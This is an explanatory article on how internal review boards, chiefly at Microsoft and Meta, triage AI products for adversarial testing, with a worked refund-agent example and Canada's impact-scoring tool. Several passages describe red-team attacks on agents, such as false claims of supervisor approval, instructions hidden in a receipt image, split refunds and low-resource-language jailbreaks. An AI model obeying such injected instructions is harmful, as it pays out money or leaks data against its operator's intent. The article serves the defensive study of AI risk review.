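# How Internal Review Boards Decide Which AI Products Get Adversarial Testing

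## What an internal review decides

Companies that develop AI products commonly review them internally before release. The reviewers judge how much harm a product could do, then decide which safeguards and tests it needs and whether it can launch. They can require adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave, leak data or cause harm, to find its failures before others do. The specialists who do this work, inside or outside the company, are its red team. A large company releases far more products than its red team can test, so reviewers triage submissions by expected risk, and most products get no red-team testing.

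Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) shows the scale of review and testing at one company. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. It also counted more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses, which are uses that get a specialist review because they meet one of its published triggers. In calendar 2025, its central AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations, or organised campaigns of attacks. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gives 67 for the year before, so testing grew by about half. Sensitive Use submissions were growing too, and about a quarter of the roughly 1,900 that Microsoft has processed since 2019 arrived in the latest twelve months.

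The published figures don't show what share of products get a red team. Dividing 100 by 2,500 gives 4%, but the two periods share only six months, and one operation can cover several products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Microsoft team had completed over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. Some operations target a model on which many products depend, and product teams also attack their own work with tools that the red team gives them. The 2,500 is also uncertain, because Microsoft describes these in one passage as cases that teams "submitted to receive guidance" and in another as pre-release reviews that it conducted, which could involve quite different amounts of scrutiny. Allowing for the number of products per operation raises the 4% only to about 5%. Counting the product teams' own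 testing might raise it much more, but the published counts leave that out.

Hiring more testers would ease the shortage but not end it. In July 2026, Microsoft announced a network of outside testers in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* and conceded that many of the highest-risk failures take specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge to find, which no single internal team can fully replicate. The work is also slow. In one experiment in *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 people attacked OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and two hardened versions of it, refining their attacks as they went. They averaged between 33 and 52 attempts per task, or roughly 34,000 in total, to test one family of weaknesses in one small model.

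### What adversarial testing adds

Much of an internal review consists of reading the product team's description, diagrams and list of safeguards. Reviewers don't have to use the product. A careful reader can catch a design flaw this way, such as an agent with no spending limit, but can't learn from the documents how the model will behave when a stranger lies to it.

In a benchmark, testers run the system on a fixed set of prompts and score the answers. This is cheap, repeatable and good for comparing models. But the prompts cover only harms that somebody has already defined, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, and they barely reflect the setting where the system will be used. The same model might help one customer write stories and summarise patient records for another, and the second use is more dangerous. A red team starts with what could go wrong in the particular product, tries something,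 and uses the response to decide what to try next. Its members also play ordinary users who run into trouble without meaning any harm.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

How much, then, is a clean result worth? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate it. Take two possibilities: a system produces harmful output at some rate p, or at half that rate. If n independent prompts all come back clean, the odds in favour of the worse possibility are multiplied by

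[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The public benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts. With that many prompts and a harm rate of 1 in 100, the odds drop to about 7% of what they were, which is solid evidence. At 1 in 1,000 they drop only to 77%, and at 1 in 100,000 they barely change. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts at the 1-in-100 rate and, by the same formula, about 4,600 at 1 in 1,000 and 460,000 at 1 in 100,000. Even at the 1-in-100,000 rate, a product that handles ten million conversations a month would fail a hundred times a month.

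Skilled attacks partly avoid this problem. If a campaign would break an unsafe system nine times in ten and a safe one once in ten, then by Kaur's arithmetic, one failed campaign gives about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. These success rates are illustrative, not measured. If an attack works equally well on safe and unsafe systems, reviewers learn nothing when it fails. The case for using scarce experts therefore depends on their ability to distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, which a high count of successful attacks does not establish.

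"AI red teaming" has no settled definition, and automated attack tools make some of it hard to distinguish from benchmarking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses this difficulty at length. When a company reports that it red-teamed a product, it may mean that specialists tested it for weeks or that somebody ran a script overnight.

When a red team breaks a product, reviewers have to decide which failures matter in that product and what the product team must do about them. They would approve very little if they refused every product that a red team could break. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack software still consistently get harmful behaviour out of the most advanced systems.

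### One product, from form to launch

Suppose a product team builds a customer-service agent that reads a customer's message, looks up the order and can issue a refund without human approval.

The team begins at intake, where it describes the product to reviewers, usually in a form. At Microsoft, employees answer a small set of fact-based questions, and software then directs them to a list of requirements. For the refund agent, the important facts are that it can move money, reads text written by strangers and can see order histories.

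Triage uses the answers to assign a risk tier, which sets how much review and testing the product must have. The agent could easily be placed in too low a tier. A team that thinks of it as a chatbot for order queries may describe it that way, and triage will then group it with chatbots that only talk. A risky product that triage treats as low-risk is called a miss. Triage's sensitivity is the share of risky products that it flags, and a company cannot calculate this from the flagged cases alone.

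If the team mentions the refunds, the power to pay out money may act as a trigger, a stated condition that moves a product into a higher tier or a special review. The case is then escalated, meaning it goes to more senior or more specialised people. In a similar real case, Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that sends emails and manages calendars on a user's behalf, went to Sensitive Use review because of its ability to act. Such uses require notification to the company's Office of Responsible AI, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* filing to the OECD.

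Testing comes next, and the red team does it if the case ranks high enough. A tester might claim that a supervisor has already approved the refund, hide an instruction to the agent in a photograph of a receipt, ask for one large refund in forty small pieces, or request somebody else's order history. At Microsoft, the red team finds the risks and the product team has to fix them. Even when a case is escalated, the product team may run the tests itself. In Microsoft's account of Cowork, the AI Red Team helped to identify the main risks, and the team building the product ran the evaluations.

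The agent then reaches a launch gate, where the company cannot release it until the team meets named requirements or someone with authority waives them. The requirements might be a cap on each refund, human approval for refunds above a certain sum, and a second round of adversarial testing. Approval can also be partial, as when Microsoft offered Cowork to a limited programme in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June. Microsoft also used a staged release for an agent that answers questions about products and prices on its website. The teams responsible halt deployment if the agent doesn't meet set quality standards, and customers can reach a human when they need one. A cautious company would probably treat the refund agent similarly.

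After launch, the team watches refund totals, logs and complaints, because only someone who stands to gain will think of certain attacks. There can be many reports to review. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The product will also change. If the team later raises the refund limit, for example, its intake answers will be out of date and the agent should go through triage again.

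### Products, models and the boards that review them

The refund agent is risky because of its job. A company that trains a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) has to review it before it has a particular job, so the company asks what the model can do. The large developers review models by capability as well as products by use. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff screen the most advanced models with benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning. A model that scores well gets a deeper assessment, with adversarial testing, of whether it could, for instance, help somebody build a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies including Anthropic and Meta also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their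 policies require further safeguards.

Microsoft describes its framework as a complement to the wider programme, and neither review can replace the other. A model may pass every test for weapons knowledge and still give a refund to any customer who repeats the request. A less capable model, well below any threshold, can cause serious harm if a hospital relies on it.

"Review board" is a loose name for whoever makes these judgements, and only some boards are actual committees. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* describes a Responsible AI Council, led jointly by the company's president and chief technology officer; a central Office of Responsible AI, which writes policy and reviews sensitive uses; a more advisory research committee called Aether; and an internal workflow tool for pre-deployment reviews. The council holds its oversight meetings quarterly, so it cannot decide 2,500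 cases a year itself. Software increasingly does the first sorting, so whoever wrote the routing rules may have effectively decided the outcome for a low-tier product months earlier.

### What the evidence can show

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world "remains limited". The evidence on internal review varies in quality. The ranking below orders it from strongest to weakest by how well it shows whether triage sends the right products to the testers. The order would change for other questions.

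Outside auditors with access to the files could in principle attack a sample of the products that triage had cleared and count how many it should have flagged. Companies tend to advertise a different kind of outside check. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), for example, cites the certification of Microsoft 365 Copilot and other products against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification is good evidence that an organisation maintains a process, but poor evidence that reviewers put a given product in the right tier.

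Post-mortems, the accounts written after something has gone wrong, come next because they start from a confirmed failure. For example, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the customer's main audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million log records, reported no evidence of customer harm, and fixed the fault. Such a case shows that a weakness reached a released product, but seldom which tier the product was in or how many similar products had no trouble, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from post-mortems.

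Leaked documents were written for colleagues, so they can reveal the actual wording of a rule or a target that the company would not have published. But a leaked rule does not prove that anyone followed it, and whoever leaked it chose what to leave out.

Staff testimony is better on that last point, since people who do the work know where practice departs from the rule. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China and traced many of their difficulties to resistance and inertia in their own organisations. Such interviews can explain how a sound procedure turns into a formality, but not how often it does. These findings also apply only loosely to the large American companies, because more than half of the participants had under a year's experience and only about six worked in-house at technology firms.

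Company reports are the weakest evidence on this question, though they make up most of the public record on triage and are often the only source for volumes and official procedure. The company chooses what to count and which cases to describe, and, as Ren and colleagues observe, it has reputational reasons to withhold bad red-team results. In the Cowork case, which is typical, Microsoft reported "a higher degree of resistance" to attack in its evaluations but gave no success rate or baseline for the comparison.

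## Intake: what product teams must tell reviewers

Internal reviewers, like outsiders who read a company's reports, learn most of what they know about a product from the people who built it. Triage relies on the product team's description, so an error in it can keep a dangerous product from reaching the red team even though no one has judged the product safe.

### What reviewers need to know

Microsoft (2022) published its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*, a long intake form, to invite outside comment. The company has since changed its intake, but reviewers would still want answers to most of the template's questions.

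Reviewers need to know the product's purpose and users first, because they can tell little about harm from a list of features. The guide that Microsoft (2022) issued with its impact assessment template uses the example of an imaginary hospital system that predicts how long each patient will stay. Staff use the predictions to allocate beds, but an insurer could use them to refuse payment for anyone who stays longer than predicted. Microsoft therefore had teams state, for each intended use, who would use the system, for what task and where.

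The imaginary team never intended the insurer's use. Under the guide, teams look for such cases by listing every use they can think of, "no matter how outlandish", and then separating the intended uses from the unsupported ones and from misuse. This seems worthwhile, because Microsoft found that all of its AI incidents in 2024 involved people trying to get around safeguards or misuse a product, rather than a malfunction or ordinary use. The finding covers only the events that Microsoft recognised as incidents, so it may miss quieter harms to ordinary users. Still, a team that describes only the intended uses will leave out much of what a red team would want to try.

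The template's data section mainly covers the data used to train and test a system. For the many teams that now build on a model someone else trained, it is more important to state which records the product can read in use, since an attacker who takes control of the product could read them too. Reviewers also need to know which model the product is built on. When Microsoft confirms a fault in one AI service, it opens companion cases for other services that use similar models, and it can do that only if it knows which services those are.

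Tools are the functions that a product can call, such as a payment system or an email account, and permissions set what it can do with them. A chatbot that tells a customer something false can also act on it if it has tools. Microsoft now treats risk as depending on how developers combine models and tools, how widely they grant access, what the product remembers and how it chains actions together. Memory deserves its own question on the intake form because an attacker can plant false information in one conversation that the product may act on in a later one.

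The 2022 template has a five-step scale for autonomy. It runs from systems where people only fix faults after an alert to systems that cannot proceed until a person approves. The step next to required approval is a system that goes ahead unless a reviewer stops it. A team could describe either of these last two as "human oversight", but only the system that requires approval will wait if the reviewer is away.

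Product teams must tell reviewers which languages a product supports, because safeguards that work in one language may fail in another. Microsoft's red team got past the safeguards of the company's small Phi models by using languages for which little data exists. Persuasion-based attacks on Phi-4 worked mostly in French and Italian. If a team tests a product in English and later adds French, the French version is still untested.

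The planned release determines how many people a mistake could affect. Microsoft opened Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's health records, to selected American adults in May 2026. Reviewers can accept more uncertainty about a release of that size than about a worldwide one if they see the results before the team expands access.

### Microsoft: from a written assessment to routing questions

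The 2022 template takes a lot of work to complete. It has 27 numbered items, and a team repeats eight of them for every intended use. The team lists everyone the system might affect, the benefits and harms to each, and how failure or misuse would affect them. It decides which of 17 goals in Microsoft's internal standard apply and proposes a remedy for each harm. The guide recommends at least one meeting for each group activity.

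Some of that work is useful in itself. In the hospital example, the team thinks of the insurer while brainstorming, and a short questionnaire might never have prompted the idea. The answers also give a reviewer claims to challenge.

But the method depends on teams having the time and skill to do it properly. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) cites earlier research in which developers often struggled even to begin such assessments and needed guidance throughout. Near the end of the template, the team itself had to answer three yes-or-no questions about whether use or misuse of the system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure them, or threaten their human rights. A yes to any of them meant reporting the system to the Office of Responsible AI. The imaginary hospital team conscientiously decides that all of its uses are sensitive, including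 the scheduling of nurses' shifts, but a real team in a hurry could answer no to all three questions.

The long form became harder to sustain as the number of cases grew. Microsoft's experts received more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024, and the yearly count has nearly doubled since. In 2024 the company combined its requirements in one workflow tool. It then rewrote its rules for risk levels and introduced the short set of factual questions with automatic routing. Teams still have to assess risks after answering the questions, but their answers determine how much assessment they must do.

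Microsoft does not list the questions in its report, but factual ones would help. An engineer can answer "Does it read messages from outside the company?" in a few seconds, and two engineers on the same project should agree. "Could this system threaten human rights?" calls for a judgement that most engineers have never had to make. With factual questions, the people who write the routing rules make that judgement instead, by deciding in advance which facts make a product dangerous. If they choose well, even a team with no knowledge of AI risk gets the right requirements, but anything they overlook leads to the wrong requirements for every product of that kind.

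Microsoft also added quality control to check that assessments suit the product. It has not said who does this, how many cases they examine or how often they change the result. These details matter because a checker who looks only for blank fields will miss false answers.

### Meta: the "instant decision"

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the American broadcaster NPR based on internal documents, describes how Meta automated more of the decision. Human reviewers previously assessed almost every new feature for risks to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of misleading or toxic content, and a feature could not reach billions of users without their approval. Under the new process, a product team completes a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that identifies the risks and sets requirements.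 The team itself then verifies that it has met those requirements.

People still review some projects, such as those with new risks or those where the team wants more advice. But manual review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it. According to the documents, Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. It was also considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and what it calls integrity, which includes violent content and falsehoods.

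Meta answered that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. This is compatible with the 90% figure, since most changes to a large app are small. It fits less well with the plans for AI safety and youth risk, unless most cases there are minor too. The defence is also somewhat circular. If software classifies a project as low-risk based on the team's own answers, a badly described project will be among the low-risk decisions that Meta automates. An audit could find it afterwards, but Allyn and Bond's article has no figures on how many decisions Meta audits or reverses.

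In March 2026 Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, gave the company's own account in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI now fills in parts of the forms, brings up the relevant requirements and scans product proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases AI makes a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases.

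That sounds like more human involvement than an instant decision. Meta may have added checks since the documents leaked, or Protti may be counting an audit of some decisions as double-checking. Checking every automated decision would not take a large staff. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 90,000 and Meta automates 90%, spending half an hour on each automated decision would occupy roughly five to 23 full-time reviewers, at a company that had about 76,000 employees in mid-2025. Reviews probably vary in length, and half an hour may be too short to find anything subtle, but on these figures removing people mainly saves waiting time.

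Waiting for review is a real problem, and there is a good case for automating routine work. Protti says that experts often spent hours gathering information and completing standard forms before a review could start. Software can check a feature against hundreds of data protection laws and treat identical answers the same way, which tired reviewers will not always do. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that automated systems could cut duplicated effort, though she wanted human checks on them. Experts can spend the time they save on minor changes, such as a new button colour, reviewing new kinds of product. This benefit depends on the company keeping its experts, and Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* that Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025.

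Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, doubted that product teams could supply the judgement the process needs. Krieger told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that their employer does not chiefly evaluate them on privacy. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Krieger left before the new process existed, so that criticism is evidence about older forms. But product teams still have the same incentive, because Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch, and processing their answers faster does not make those answers more candid.

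The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, raises a more general objection. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI reproduces patterns from its training, so a system that learned from Meta's past reviews would repeat Meta's past leniency and could not identify new risks or understand a product's social setting. The claim about new risks is too sweeping, as a current language model can suggest misuses that nobody listed for it. The point about leniency is stronger, but it applies to software that learns from old decisions, not to software that follows written rules. Written rules can be lenient too, but an auditor can read them. It is unclear how much Meta relies on each kind of software. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* observed that Protti's memo on the job cuts referred to "consistent and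 automated processes" and not to AI, whereas his later article puts AI at the centre.

Meta's headquarters in Ireland will keep making decisions about products and user data in the EU, according to an internal announcement that NPR saw. If reviewers there object to features that software has approved elsewhere, Meta will have some evidence of what the software overlooks.

Neither NPR nor Protti describes how a Meta product gets from the questionnaire to a red team. Most of the reviews concern ordinary app features that would never need red teaming. The dispute still matters for adversarial testing because when an AI product receives an instant decision, there may be no human reviewer to notice that it needs testing.

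### Where intake breaks

Sometimes nobody files the intake form for a product. Version 2 of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022) made teams responsible for comparing their own systems with the Sensitive Use definitions and reporting any match. If a team doesn't know about the rule, it won't report its product, and the product will be missing from every count of submissions. In September 2024 the company gave internal teams a dashboard that tracks who has joined the workflow tool and completed the requirements. The dashboard will show a half-finished form but not a product that nobody has registered. To find unregistered products, a company would have to compare its filings with an independent record, such as a list of every system that calls its AI models. Microsoft says its newer tools build on existing inventories of models and services, which might make such a comparison possible.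 Systems built for a single customer are probably the easiest to overlook, because they may have no public launch. But they made up nearly 30% of Sensitive Use cases in the year to June 2026, so at least some of the people who build them do report.

Optimistic answers are harder to detect. A team can give one without lying, because it has spent months on its safeguards and naturally believes they work. The 2022 template required, at minimum, that the product manager verify that the assessment was complete, though a complete assessment can still be wrong.

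A company can rely less on the product team by collecting facts directly. In 2025 Microsoft was connecting its workflow tool to the systems that train its models, to record training details automatically. Meta's scanning of code could serve a similar purpose, because code that calls a payment service is better evidence than a manager's assurance that the product can't spend money. Pre-filled forms are less reassuring if the AI takes its answers from the team's own proposal, because the form then repeats the proposal's optimism and the team may approve the text without reading it closely.

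Even an honest, careful team can fail to mention a danger if the form has no question about it. The 2022 template has no question about tools or permissions, so a team would have to think of mentioning them under "system features". The omission was understandable in 2022, when few products could act on their own. Copilot Cowork later went to Sensitive Use review because it could act on its own, although none of the three published triggers mentions that ability.

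Adding an intake question doesn't help reviewers examine existing products. When the EU's AI Act banned certain practices, such as social scoring, Microsoft wrote screening questions and sent them to engineering teams as a survey about systems already on the market. Experts read the responses and followed up on unclear answers. The questions then stayed in the workflow tool for new systems. This is a good model for any newly discovered risk, though repeating it every few months would take a lot of work.

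Products also change after the team has filed the form. During 2024, Microsoft saw more teams replace an application's underlying model, add images or sound, or support more languages. Its template required teams to update the form at least once a year, and also when they added an intended use and before each new release stage. A customer-service assistant might get a new model without changing its intended use or release stage, so the answers on its form could stay out of date for most of a year.

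Some product changes are predictable. *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard v2*, a completed copy of the template for New Zealand's GovGPT pilot, describes the first release as a tool with spoken English on a public agency's website. It lists fluent spoken Māori as a future addition and mentions a possible standalone website or mobile version. A reviewer could use such answers to set conditions in advance, such as requiring the team to return before it adds Māori, so that the return doesn't depend on someone remembering.

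### The refund agent with one answer changed

A small detail can change a product's route, as with the customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The form, figures and routing rule below are invented.

| Question | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer questions about orders and settle refund requests |
| Users | Any customer |
| Foreseeable misuse | Customers claim refunds that they are not owed |
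| Data it can read | Names, addresses and order histories |
| Underlying model | A general-purpose model from an outside supplier |
| Tools and permissions | Looks up orders; pays refunds of up to $150 |
| Human approval | None before payment |
| Languages | English and Spanish |
| Planned release | All customers at once |

The company's rule puts a product in the high tier if it reads text from strangers, can move money, and acts without human approval. The agent meets all three conditions. A specialist reads the form, sees that the team plans to release the agent to everyone at once, and asks for a smaller trial. The red team then spends a week before the launch decision trying to persuade the agent, in both languages, to issue refunds.

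Suppose the team had instead answered the question on human approval with "A supervisor reviews every refund". This is true, because a supervisor goes through a list of the day's refunds each evening. But the routing software treats review as approval, so the agent no longer meets the third condition and drops to the standard tier. The team runs a fixed set of prompts to check for offensive language and wrong order details, confirms that the agent has passed, and launches it. The product is the same as before, but nobody has tested how the agent responds when told that a supervisor already agreed to the refund.

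If the agent settles 400 refunds a day, as much as $60,000 could leave the company before the supervisor opens the list. A better question would be "How much can the product pay out before a person approves it?" The answer here is up to $60,000 a day, even with the evening review. The company could also check the agent's permissions in the payment system and put any product that can pay out money in the high tier, whatever the team writes about approval. One mistaken answer would then not be enough to exempt a product from red-team testing, but the red team would have to test some agents that pay nothing until a person approves it.

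## Sorting products by how they will be used

The refund agent went to the red team under an invented rule about what it could read, spend and do unsupervised. Microsoft publishes a real rule for its own products, and it concerns what a product could do to people. A product is a Sensitive Use, in Microsoft's terms, if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides who gets healthcare first would;
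- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might;
- restrict a person's human rights, as computer vision in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble.

The specialists who review a Sensitive Use can impose requirements beyond the company's usual ones.

The rule is very broad if read literally. It could cover even a recipe chatbot, which could injure someone with a nut allergy. Which products it covers therefore depends mostly on the meaning of words such as "significant," for which Microsoft has not published a threshold.

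Restricted uses are a separate category. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), they carry specific restrictions, typically on development or deployment, and the Office of Responsible AI defines them and periodically updates the list. Microsoft's 2022 standard required teams to compare their systems with the list at least once a year and follow "the requirements for the Restricted Use", which suggests that some restricted uses could go ahead under conditions. The company's 2026 report is stricter about AI applications that Microsoft obtains from other developers, saying that deployments in restricted categories "cannot proceed". Because the list is not public, outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft has tightened its rules for all restricted uses or holds other developers' applications to a stricter rule than its own.

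Microsoft's public rules for customers may hint at what the restricted list contains. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s Facial-Recognition Ban Points to Growing Qualms Over Privacy* reported that in May 2024 the company barred customers from using its AI service for facial recognition by or for American police. Microsoft also forbids customers to use its synthetic voice feature to impersonate politicians misleadingly. After a Sensitive Use review, Microsoft can still refuse a product that is not on the restricted list. According to Biometric Update, Microsoft once turned down a Californian police department that wanted real-time facial recognition through body-worn and dashboard cameras, calling that use "premature".

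Refusals of that kind are probably rare, but Microsoft does not publish a count. It reports about 450 submissions in the year to June 2026, or about nine a week. More than 30% involved agents or other software that acts with some autonomy. Nearly 30% were custom solutions, of which about a fifth (roughly 28) were in healthcare and life sciences and a tenth (roughly 13) in financial services. The financial number seems low for an industry that makes lending decisions, although banks may build such systems themselves.

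### Three products against the triggers

Copilot Health, which draws on people's health records and wearable devices, easily meets the injury trigger. Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight. Together, the pain and the flight could indicate a blood clot, so a reassuring answer could be fatal. The life-opportunities trigger fits less well because Copilot Health doesn't decide who gets care, though Microsoft noted in 2025 that health projects often meet both triggers.

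Oddly, Microsoft says it reviewed the product because health information is sensitive, not for either of those reasons. That is a privacy concern, which the triggers cover only if privacy counts as a human right. The review dealt mostly with bad advice. The product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified two main risks: answers that don't rest on credible sources and answers that lack context about the user. To address these, the team made the product ask follow-up questions and favour established medical sources. More than 250 clinicians evaluated it, and the team ran red-team exercises on unusual cases.

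The Licensing Navigator is an internal search tool that answers more than 1,000 questions a week from employees about Microsoft's software licences. It draws on the company's product terms and over 300 selected web pages, and links each answer to the relevant clause. It also supports Microsoft's business partners through another assistant. A wrong answer could lead a partner to buy the wrong licence or break a contract, but it is unlikely to injure anyone or take away their rights. None of the triggers applies, and Microsoft does not mention a Sensitive Use review in its account of the tool.

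By the same reasoning, the refund agent would get no specialist review at Microsoft under a strict reading of the triggers. It could lose a company $60,000 in a day, but the triggers cover only threats to individuals' rights, safety and prospects.

Copilot Cowork, the email and calendar agent, is the hardest of the three to place, because it went to review for its ability to act and no trigger mentions that. The trigger for effects on life opportunities could apply if a manager asked Cowork to read everybody's email and pick the people to dismiss. Microsoft evidently thought of something similar, because Cowork refuses to evaluate individual employees or to profile people by protected characteristics. But an ordinary chatbot with access to the same mailbox could also help pick them, so this use doesn't depend on Cowork's ability to act.

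The main risks the reviewers identified also have little to do with the triggers, since they are ways an agent can fail regardless of who is harmed: attacks that get the agent to ignore its safeguards, hidden instructions in the material it reads, harmful output, and inaccuracy. Microsoft's remedies include asking the user to approve any action that sends or changes content, unless the user's original instructions already allowed it. That exception is an obvious target for testing, because a broad enough first instruction might allow almost anything.

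### Rules that Microsoft has not published

Copilot Voice is a similar case to Cowork. Microsoft put it through Sensitive Use review in 2024, reasoning that new modalities such as voice bring new risks. According to Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, the feature that lets Microsoft 365 Copilot remember users between conversations went through the same review. Speech, memory and independent action are capabilities a product has regardless of what people use it for. The specialists who handle these cases belong to a programme called Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies, and in practice they may decide what to review more by whether the technology is new than by the triggers.

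Some of this rule is probably in writing. Under Microsoft's rebuilt Responsible AI Standard, teams first identify which capabilities or scenarios in their product call for additional risk assessment. That seems to describe a list of capability triggers, although "additional risk assessment" need not mean a Sensitive Use review. Reviewers may instead read the three published triggers broadly, since an agent that can send email could damage anybody's prospects. But nearly every product Microsoft makes would then meet a trigger, and reviewers would need a further rule to choose among them.

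Judging by Microsoft's own numbers, being an agent does not seem to be enough to make a product a Sensitive Use case. One summary in its report says that 30% of the nearly 2,500 generative AI releases it assessed, or about 750, were related to agents. If all of these had become Sensitive Use cases, they would have outnumbered the cases the whole programme received. The programme received around 140 cases involving agents or autonomy, fewer than one for every five agentic releases. The 30% may be a mistake, since the rest of the report gives that figure only for Sensitive Use cases. If it is right, something else separates Cowork from the other agents, perhaps its access to people's email or the number of businesses that would use it.

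This makes it difficult to check Microsoft's sorting from outside. The company's descriptions of Browse with Copilot, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, and of a memory feature for developers' agents do not mention Sensitive Use review. They are only a sentence or two long, so the omission proves little. A published rule would at least let readers tell whether those products should have gone to review.

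Selecting products for review because they are new can also miss risks in later products of the same kind. The fortieth email agent may have wider permissions than the first and still look routine. Microsoft reasonably addresses this by turning what it learns into standing requirements for particular scenarios, such as agentic AI, which apply every time the scenario comes up. It can revise these faster than its core rules, which may explain why it doesn't publish the details, since a list that changes every few months would soon mislead people. But Microsoft publishes and revises its rules for frontier models, so it could presumably do the same here.

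### One trigger or a total score

Microsoft's published rule works like a smoke alarm. A single yes sends the product to review, and no number of reassuring answers elsewhere can cancel it. The other common design adds up points. Each answer a has a weight w, the total is

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

and the tier depends on the range in which S falls. A product can then reach a high tier through many moderate risks, none of which would have set off an alarm alone.

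The large AI companies don't publish scoring rules of this kind, but Canada's federal government does. Its departments must complete a questionnaire for systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as who gets a benefit or a work permit. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points make up the raw score. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. In symbols, with R for the raw score and M for the mitigation score:

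- current score = R, if M is below 61.6
- current score = 0.85 × R, if M is 61.6 or more

The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines one of four impact levels. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high). Higher levels bring stricter peer review and more human involvement in decisions.

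Suppose a department wants software to recommend which benefit claims to refuse. The scores in the last column are invented.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | This system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 92 |

The raw score of 92 is 54% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. The system stays there if the department has 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd point earns the discount, which lowers the score to 78.2, or 46% of the maximum, and moves the system to Level II. For any raw score between about 87 and 99, one mitigation point can determine whether the government treats a system's impact as high or moderate.

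Real assessments can come close to a boundary too. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps sort old claims awaiting recalculation show a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. An earlier edition of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had maximums of 126 and 46 for these scores. If the department used that edition, the model scored 24%, with no discount for mitigation, and three more points would have moved it to Level II. At Level I, it needed no peer review or public notice.

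### How each design fails

Under Canada's weights, a grave risk can have little effect on a system's total score. The 20 impact questions cover people's rights, health and livelihoods, and whether the system's effects can be reversed. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20, and no points anywhere else, would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is rated "moderate impact". No real system would score zero everywhere else. Still, the worst answer to a single impact question adds only 2.6 points on average, and each impact level spans about 42.

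The data questions, on matters such as personal information and security classification, are together worth more than the impact questions. A system that scored nothing on data couldn't reach Level IV, because everything else adds up to only 67% of the total. Adding questions can also make the old ones count for less. The impact area's maximum rose from 42 points in the earlier edition to 52, yet its share of the total fell from 33% to 31%.

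Two other features of the Canadian tool would be dangerous in a company's triage. When a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the instructions are to choose the lowest-scoring option, so a team that never investigated a danger gets the same score as one that investigated and found nothing. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, so a department can earn the full discount without doing anything about the danger that made its score high.

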